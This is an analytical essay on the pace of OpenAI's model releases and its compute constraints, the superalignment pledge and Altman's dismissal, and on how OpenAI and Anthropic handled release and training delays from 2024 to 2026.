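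| Interval | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | June 2020 to 14 March 2023 | 33 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 March 2023 to 13 May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4 to the preview of o1 | 14 March 2023 to 12 September 2024 | 18 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 14 March 2023 to 27 February 2025 | 23 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 14 March 2023 to 7 August 2025 | 29 months |

OpenAI took four months less to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it released two important models along the way. The gap between training runs was also similar. GPT-3 was on sale by June 2020, and Branwen guessed that training for GPT-4 began around February 2022, at least 20 months after GPT-3 was finished. The gap after GPT-4 was about 21 months. If Branwen's guess is right, OpenAI was about as quick to start its next big model after GPT-4 as it had been after GPT-3, when few people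 had heard of the company, although it trained GPT-3.5 during the earlier gap.

Model names are a poor measure of pace because OpenAI chooses them and has not always used them consistently. Chen said the company looks at how much a model has gained from more computing power and better methods. By that standard, a tenfold gain raised the version number by 0.5, so OpenAI named its February 2025 model GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o.

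Each whole-number step between GPT versions used to mean roughly a hundredfold increase in training computation, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 calculations for pre-training, a million times as many as the 2019 model GPT-2. But GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes this partly to OpenAI's shift towards post-training. It adds that GPT-5's total was probably higher if the experiments that led to it are counted.

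When Altman spoke about GPT-5 in 2023, he probably had in mind a much larger model than the one that eventually got the name. In March 2024 he still expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Fortune (2024). His promise not to train "GPT-5" for six months therefore left OpenAI free to train almost anything else, including a moderately stronger model under another name. There is no evidence that it did so in those months.

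### Chips for a larger training run

If GPT-4's training took three months, a run with ten times as much computation would take two and a half years on the same chips, and one with a hundred times as much would take 25 years. A company that wants to finish in a few months therefore needs more chips, faster chips, or much more efficient methods.

In 2023, Nvidia's newer H100 chip cost about $40,000 and did roughly three times as much work as its predecessor. If GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 of the older chips, which is close to outside estimates, a run of the same length with ten times the computation would have needed about 83,000 H100s. The chips alone would have cost $3.3 billion, a quarter of all that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. OpenAI would also have needed buildings, electricity and a network to connect the chips.

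Altman complained about the shortage throughout the year. In May he told the Senate that OpenAI was "so short on GPUs" that it would be better if people used its products less. In November he described a "brutal crunch" in the supply of Nvidia's chips. Quartz's *What OpenAI's latest batch of chips says about the future of AI* reported that OpenAI had by then received some H100s and expected more soon, and that Altman thought 2024 would be better.

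Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough computing power to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the training over several, according to a passage quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. This was harder than training GPT-4, because the chips had to keep exchanging results over longer distances, and the team had to change how it tracked the model's progress.

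A rough calculation gives a similar date. The computing power of the largest clusters has grown about twelvefold every two years since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 22 months. Counted from August 2022, that is June 2024, very close to when OpenAI seems to have started. A hundredfold increase would have taken until 2026. The growth rate is partly a result of the race itself, because companies order more chips to catch up or stay ahead, so the calculation shows what was normal rather than what was physically possible.

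### Comparing the four explanations

The best explanation for the late start is the shortage of chips, together with the year of preparation that such a large run needed. This matches what Altman said at the time and what his engineers said later, and OpenAI began training a few months after its chip supply improved. OpenAI did find enough chips for Arrakis, but that model was meant to match GPT-4, which takes far fewer chips than training a clearly better one.

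OpenAI's own choices also contributed to the shortage. The company used many of its chips to answer users' questions, and in 2023 it kept cutting prices and adding features that attracted more users, even though Altman said it would be better if people used the products less. It could have kept ChatGPT smaller and given more chips to research, but that would have meant giving up revenue and the commercial lead it was building.

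The preparation required made a quick start difficult even with enough chips. Arrakis had shown that a design can work in small tests and fail in a big model, and a failed run on tens of thousands of scarce chips would have been very expensive. GPT-4.5 needed hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to its developers. Altman may also have doubted that size was the best way forward. At the MIT event he predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models", according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). But OpenAI was then beginning work on its largest model yet, so his doubts cannot have been very strong.

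Weaker competition may have made OpenAI more comfortable with the delay. With the best public model already on sale, it could spend the spring on a cheaper one and let a new line of research develop. But it began planning GPT-4.5 within weeks of releasing GPT-4, which suggests it wasn't slowing down. Google confirmed on 10 May that it was training Gemini, and six days later Altman told the Senate that OpenAI still had no plans to train GPT-5 before the middle of November. News of a serious challenger should have tempted OpenAI to start sooner if it could easily have done so.

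Deliberate caution is the least supported explanation for the delay, mainly because of Altman's own testimony. A Senate hearing about the dangers of AI was the ideal place to present the delay as a safety measure, as he had just done with the wait before GPT-4's release. Instead he said he saw no danger serious enough to stop OpenAI from training the next model. He did tell the Financial Times in November that predicting a model's abilities before training was important for safety, and some of the preparatory work would have helped with that. But engineers could also use those predictions to judge whether a very expensive run was worth starting.

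OpenAI's new training run was not a response to losing its lead. OpenAI announced the run less than three months after Claude 3 Opus caught up with GPT-4 in March 2024, but the project was already about a year old by then, and OpenAI must have arranged for the new cluster even earlier.

### Whether a close race would have brought an earlier start

Even a company in a close race could not have trained a model ten times as large as GPT-4 in early 2023 unless it had ordered the chips well before. A large cluster takes a year or more to plan, buy and build, so the chips OpenAI had in early 2023 depended mostly on decisions it and Microsoft had made by 2022, before OpenAI had a public capability lead that could make it complacent. Its lead in 2023 could still affect how it used those chips and how many it ordered for 2024.

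If a rival had been close behind, OpenAI could have skipped Arrakis and trained a model two or three times as large as GPT-4, taken chips away from ChatGPT, or learned to train across several clusters sooner. It could also have cut short the year of preparation and accepted a higher risk of failure. These measures might have brought a larger run forward from spring 2024 to the last months of 2023, when the first H100s had arrived. A gain of about half a year seems plausible, but a much larger one does not. Google's slow progress towards matching GPT-4, despite its wealth and its own AI chips, somewhat supports this estimate.

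OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this, especially the orders for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, with the promised and actual delivery dates. If the chips arrived in early 2024 and training began within weeks, the start date depended on hardware. If the chips had already been ready for months, there was another reason for the delay. Monthly figures on how the company divided its chips between serving users and research would show how much of the shortage was its own choice.

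Early schedules for GPT-4's successor would also help, especially if they included reasons for moving the date. Minutes from OpenAI's board or the Deployment Safety Board might show whether anyone had set a safety condition for starting training, rather than for release. The clearest proof of caution would be a proposal to start earlier that OpenAI's leaders rejected because of the danger, when the chips and the design were ready. No such proposal has become public.

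## Safety spending and board oversight during the lead

OpenAI could have spent more on safety research without delaying any product, but it was short of chips in 2023, so any chips it gave to safety researchers had to come from ChatGPT or from work on new models. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, but people close to the team in charge later said the team had received a small fraction of that. The nonprofit board was supposed to keep the company to its mission, but several directors came to distrust what Altman told them. They dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

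### The superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and nobody knew how to control it. Methods such as RLHF depend on people judging a model's answers, so they stop working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

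The team gave itself four years to solve the problem. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align stronger systems. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for this work over the four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. It was still a large commitment. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman's record for The New Yorker in April 2026, wrote that it was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

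They also reported that Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, but switched to the idea of an in-house team in spring 2023. Leike told them, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Many of OpenAI's researchers cared about these dangers, and some had already left to found Anthropic, so the company had a commercial reason to make the promise as well as a principled one.

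### How much computing power the team got

Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Kahn (2024) had first reported the shortfall two years earlier, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but the sources said its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Some of these sources may also have spoken to The New Yorker, but the two accounts agree, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

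OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%, so the exact size of the shortfall is harder to determine. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI meant 5% of its July 2023 computing power each year, and its total then doubled, a team with 2% of the new total would have the equivalent of 4% of the old one, somewhat less than the 5% it was due. A team with 1% of the new total would have the equivalent of 2%, less than half of what it was due.

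OpenAI could also argue that the promise covered all research on the problem, since it had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But according to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, one of OpenAI's most senior executives did not think the company could keep the promise, and the disagreement was not just about how to count the chips.

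In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A source told Kahn that a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. In public posts, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones.

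That is a defensible view of what safety research should look like, and the 1% to 2% does not include OpenAI's other safety work, such as its tests of GPT-4. But the company had chosen the 20% figure itself. It opened Code Interpreter to all ChatGPT subscribers the day after making the promise, and for the rest of the year it kept adding products that needed chips. The superalignment team's experience is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI usually favored products over safety research when the two competed for scarce chips.

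### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI did more to bind itself in December 2023, when it published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework set rules for testing new models in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI would rate the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power used in training doubled.

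OpenAI would not release a model whose risk it still rated high after adding safeguards, and it would stop developing one whose risk it still rated critical. An internal group would advise the company's leaders, whose decisions the board could overrule. OpenAI had now published the kind of release conditions that Nathan Labenz had asked about in vain when he tested GPT-4.

This is evidence that OpenAI used part of its time in the lead to prepare for more dangerous models. However, the rules came too late to slow the release of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI would run most of the tests and judge the results itself. OpenAI may also have written the rules for reasons unrelated to its lead, since Anthropic, which was behind, had published a similar policy three months earlier.

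### What the directors knew about safety reviews

The board could restrain OpenAI only if it knew what the company was about to release and whether anyone had checked it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that she was at first "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure. According to The Mendocino Voice, she thought OpenAI had designed the structure to resist investor pressure, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed.

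OpenAI's directors found out about ChatGPT after its release, and they also got a misleading account of GPT-4's safety approvals. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them that the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft, had approved three somewhat controversial additions to the model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey. GPT-4 was still three months from release, so there was time to review the other two, but the board learned of the error only because Toner had checked.

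According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman also briefed the board for many hours without mentioning Microsoft's unapproved test in India, and McCauley learned of it from an employee instead. A board responsible for safety would want to know that a partner had bypassed a review of OpenAI's most powerful model, even if Altman considered the test Microsoft's mistake.

Another dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the safety board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* recounts Murati's testimony that Altman had said it did not. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that this was the legal department's view, but the company's top lawyer denied having said so. The case for a lighter review of an updated GPT-4 would not excuse misreporting the legal advice.

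Even a well-informed board would have had limited power to enforce one of OpenAI's main promises not to race. The company's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious developer that comes close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, asked Altman to protect this clause in the first deal with Microsoft, and Altman agreed. According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei found as the deal was closing that it gave Microsoft the power to block any merger. They wrote that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and that Altman does not remember this.

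### Altman's dismissal and return

Sutskever had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before he acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He confided in Toner and gathered some seventy pages of internal messages as evidence. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying".

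On 17 November 2023 a board majority of Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave hardly any details. They made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Altman resisted from his house in San Francisco, where he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

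The new directors included Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new members lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced. The superalignment team lost its strongest advocate because Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get chips after that. Another said chips had been hard to get from the start, so the failed dismissal probably made an existing shortage worse.

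### What the trial did and did not decide

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given about $38 million. According to Quartz (2026), he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and send more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to hurt a rival of Musk's company, xAI. Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty, which produced the fullest public account so far of Altman's dismissal.

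Toner testified that there was no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also said, in testimony quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, that two members of his management team had raised concerns and that he had manipulated the board's procedures. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

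Murati agreed that Altman was sometimes deceptive. She said he told people what they wanted to hear and gave different people opposite messages, but that her concern was "Sam creating chaos" rather than safety. She had still wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times, and pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had removed him.

Altman testified that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and that the board explained little beyond saying he had not been forthcoming. He denied being dishonest. Farrow and Marantz report that the directors pressed him on a call after the dismissal to admit a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." He told the reporters he did not recall saying it.

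These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, and Murati now runs a competing company. But their criticisms overlap with Sutskever's, even though he changed sides during the crisis. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the magazine's reporters also drew on documents compiled by Amodei, who had left OpenAI years before the board acted. So many senior people with different interests are unlikely to have invented the same complaint.

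The jury did not rule on any of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, its nine members found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding the same day. Fortune (2026) reported her saying that there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk said he would appeal.

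Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the finding ended the case before jurors could weigh the merits, so OpenAI won without the court deciding whether it had betrayed its mission. The verdict neither clears Altman of the directors' accusations nor confirms them. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question of release speed, because the lawsuit was mainly about money and control.

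One witness, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, did discuss releases directly. He testified that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely saying it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer and asked him to assume that this had happened. His testimony therefore supports the board's right to act on such conduct, but it is not evidence that the conduct took place.

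### Whether fast releases caused the dismissal

The board dismissed Altman eleven days after the developer conference at which OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence since then is mostly against the idea, which some people had at the time, that the board was trying to slow the company down. Shear said within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever's concerns went back to about the end of 2022, before most of the 2023 releases.

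OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced the firm's conclusion that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". This finding has limited weight by itself, because the firm worked for the board that took over when Altman returned, and OpenAI never published a full report. Farrow and Marantz wrote that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. But Toner, who had good reason to present the dismissal as a stand for safety, gave much the same explanation as the firm.

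Releases still played an indirect part, because several of the times directors felt misled or uninformed involved a new product or its safety review. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The directors also cared about honesty partly because of what OpenAI was building. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behavior did not create the right conditions for making a safe AGI.

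Release speed by itself was therefore probably not a cause of the dismissal. If Altman had released the same products on the same dates but kept the board fully informed, the directors would have had a much weaker case against him. No public evidence shows that he refused a board request to hold back a model. The dismissal therefore shows little about how the board would have handled a dispute over speed, though it shows that the directors lacked the information they needed to raise one.

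### The pressure from employees and investors

OpenAI's lead had made many of its employees rich on paper. In November 2023 they were waiting to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and it already had the rights and the computers they would need to continue. The board could legally refuse to reinstate Altman, but doing so might have left it in charge of a company with almost no staff.

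Many employees had reasons besides money to support Altman. They liked him and did not understand why the board had fired him. Murati and Sutskever both had serious complaints about him but supported his return because they feared that OpenAI would collapse. Murati said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors made the situation worse by explaining so little. Toner also blamed Murati, who she said would not tell her team about her part in the decision and "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow".

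Removing a popular chief executive without warning is also much more disruptive than postponing a model. Employees had accepted the long wait for GPT-4 and might have accepted another delay if the board had given clear reasons. But a long delay, like the dismissal, would have threatened the value of employees' shares, Microsoft's return on its investment and OpenAI's lead over Google.

OpenAI's structure formally allowed the board to resist pressure from investors, as McCauley had believed, but the board could not stop employees from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. The company's success made both threats more serious, because its researchers were now the most sought-after in the field and Microsoft, its largest investor, had built products around their work. To use the lead to slow down, the board would have needed the support of either the employees or Microsoft, and in November 2023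 it had neither.

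## Release decisions after the lead ended, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI was ahead, it spent about seven months preparing GPT-4 for release and two weeks preparing ChatGPT. These cases alone can't show how the lead affected its decisions, because the company's products, staff and experience were changing at the same time. Later decisions are a useful comparison because rivals were about level with OpenAI from spring 2024, and in April 2026 Anthropic was briefly ahead in one dangerous ability, breaking into computer systems.

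### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, two months after Claude 3 Opus caught up with GPT-4 and a day before Google opened its annual developer conference. GPT-4o was the first major model OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework, the rules on dangerous abilities it had published five months earlier.

The Washington Post reported that July that safety staff had felt pressured to finish the tests in time for the launch. One person told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team said the tests took one week, which was enough time to complete them but tight. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

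The single week covers only the framework's own tests. OpenAI later wrote in GPT-4o's system card that more than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, and its rules allowed it to release models at that level. GPT-4o was not much more capable with text than the versions of GPT-4 already on sale. OpenAI had made a late final check before, when its staff tested the launch version of GPT-4 only four days before its release.

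Setting the launch date before testing is harder to defend. The framework was meant to let a bad test result stop a release, which is very awkward to do when the date is already set and the tests have been given a week.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, had less than a week.

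OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI published updated rules shortly after the report, and The Decoder described them as combining automated tests with in-depth reviews.

Automated testing works well for dangers that somebody has already identified. A computer can put the same thousand questions to every new version of a model in a few hours, which would take people weeks. Automation works less well for dangers nobody has thought of, because finding them takes time and open-ended exploration, like that of the chemist who connected GPT-4 to outside tools.

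The total testing time may also have shrunk less than the report suggests. OpenAI published test results for o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so it had some version of the model for almost four months before release. Testers who get a nearly final version for a few days may be checking work that others did on earlier versions. But OpenAI warned in 2023 that tests of early versions of GPT-4 could not establish what the released version could do.

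Competition was closer by then. Google had released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, and OpenAI no longer had a clear public lead in capability. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often, in smaller steps, and its staff had two more years of practice. Any of these changes could have shortened the tests. The sources who blamed competition could see the pressure they were under more easily than measure its effect.

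### A safety rule that depends on rivals

On 15 April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a second version of its framework. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

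Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. The argument for the clause is that a careful company prevents little harm by withholding a dangerous ability that anyone can get from a careless one. The argument against it is that the least careful developer could then weaken everyone else's rules. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

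The clause does not mention who is ahead. OpenAI could invoke it while far ahead if a weaker rival released something dangerous, but not merely because OpenAI had fallen behind. Still, a company with a clear lead would rarely need the clause, because its rivals would have few systems as dangerous as its own. It became useful to OpenAI when other companies could build comparable models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also focuses on three kinds of dangerous ability, down from four in 2023, and no longer requires tests of how well a model can persuade people. This change in testing has no obvious connection to rivals.

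### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many standard benchmarks. About two weeks later Altman told staff that the company was in a code red, three years after Google had declared its own over ChatGPT. According to press reports of the memo, he postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health assistants, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal.

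GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come out 97 days after GPT-5. OpenAI also released a new image model on 16 December. These dates suggest that OpenAI sped up in response to a challenger, but Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped but was not why it came out that week.

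If Simo was right, the memo can have affected only the last stage of the work. Ten days would also be too short to train a new model. Altman's order was partly a decision about priorities, since it slowed some products to speed up others. OpenAI had also released new features about once a month in 2023, while it was comfortably ahead, so it did not need a code red to release quickly.

OpenAI's models had become more dangerous by the company's own measure. Since summer 2025 it had treated its strongest models as high-risk in biology and added safeguards before releasing them. If danger alone had set its pace, OpenAI would have been spending longer on each model than it had in 2023.

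### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic was in the opposite situation on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and did not offer it to the public. Instead, it gave access to technology and cybersecurity companies through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

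The danger was fairly concrete. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. By June, its initial group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

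Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

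Anthropic's lead over other companies was large but brief. Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the institute's expert-level tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The expert level is one of four in a set of only 95 tasks, so chance could easily account for GPT-5.5's advantage of 2.8 points. On 30 April Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use it.

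The measured lead therefore lasted at most 23 days. Anthropic's private capability lead over OpenAI was probably smaller, because OpenAI's model was on general sale by the end of April and must have been well into development when Anthropic made its announcement.

### How long the restriction lasted

Anthropic made Mythos-level abilities available to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Claude Fable 5 was the general version, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 blocked answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and passed most such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

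Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Nolan that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". But a week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 more partners and said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

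There are two plausible explanations for such a quick change. Anthropic had written that the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and it may have accepted safeguards that were strong but not precise. Penn acknowledged that Fable 5 would probably block some harmless requests at first. Or commercial pressure may have brought the release forward. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale for at least 40 days, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. No public evidence shows that either fact shortened the restriction, but GPT-5.5's availability weakened the case for continuing it.

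Anthropic expected rivals to catch up all along. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic used this expectation to argue both for delay, because defenders need time before such models spread, and for a quick release, because hundreds of thousands of organizations would need the model to protect themselves.

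Anthropic's decision to block particular subjects is good evidence that the company was really worried about misuse. A shortage of chips could explain part of the restriction, since Fable 5 cost developers twice as much as Opus 4.8, which suggests it was expensive to run. But a shortage would not explain the blocks. At least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran entirely on the new model, so passing the rest to Opus 4.8 saved little computing power.

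The US government then imposed a delay of its own in June, when it used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. Because the government ordered the suspension, it is not evidence of how Anthropic would have used a lead.

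Anthropic had quietly held back its first chatbot in 2022, but this time it announced that it had a much stronger model and was restricting it. The announcement made Anthropic's restraint easier to notice and copy, but it also showed rivals what was possible.

### Slowing research as well as releases

A developer can keep using a model that it holds back from the public. By 2026, AI models were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, so a company could delay a release and still speed up its research.

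Anthropic's written rules came to tie slowing down to its position in the race. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, had dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the hope that a leader will use its lead to improve safety. The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, so the promise would no longer bind it if it believed a hidden rival was ahead, even if that rival did not exist.

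In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought the idea had "made little sense" in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. If he is right, OpenAI gave up less by not slowing its research in 2023 than critics assume. But slowing down can also allow time to write laws, or help in avoiding a race, which was Anthropic's own reason for holding back Claude in 2022.

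On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as observing that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

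Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay, which makes it look more like a leader's free choice than a reaction to a scare. However, Anthropic was continuing its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, and outsiders can't check whether the training run would otherwise have been ready in November. The company could also afford to wait because it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market listing (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

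Anthropic's own figures give a rough idea of how much difference six weeks made. They come from a paper by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, which the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) summarizes at length. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Fable 5, released five months before Fable 5.2, had scored 169.9, so Anthropic was gaining about 1.9 points a month. At that rate, a three-point lead amounts to about seven weeks of progress.

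The delay was therefore almost as long as Anthropic's public capability lead, although Anthropic tested its own models under more favorable settings than OpenAI's. It is less clear how the two companies' unreleased models compared, because Anthropic's best scored 186.3 but Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits and cross each one only once they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. He suggested basing the limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model.

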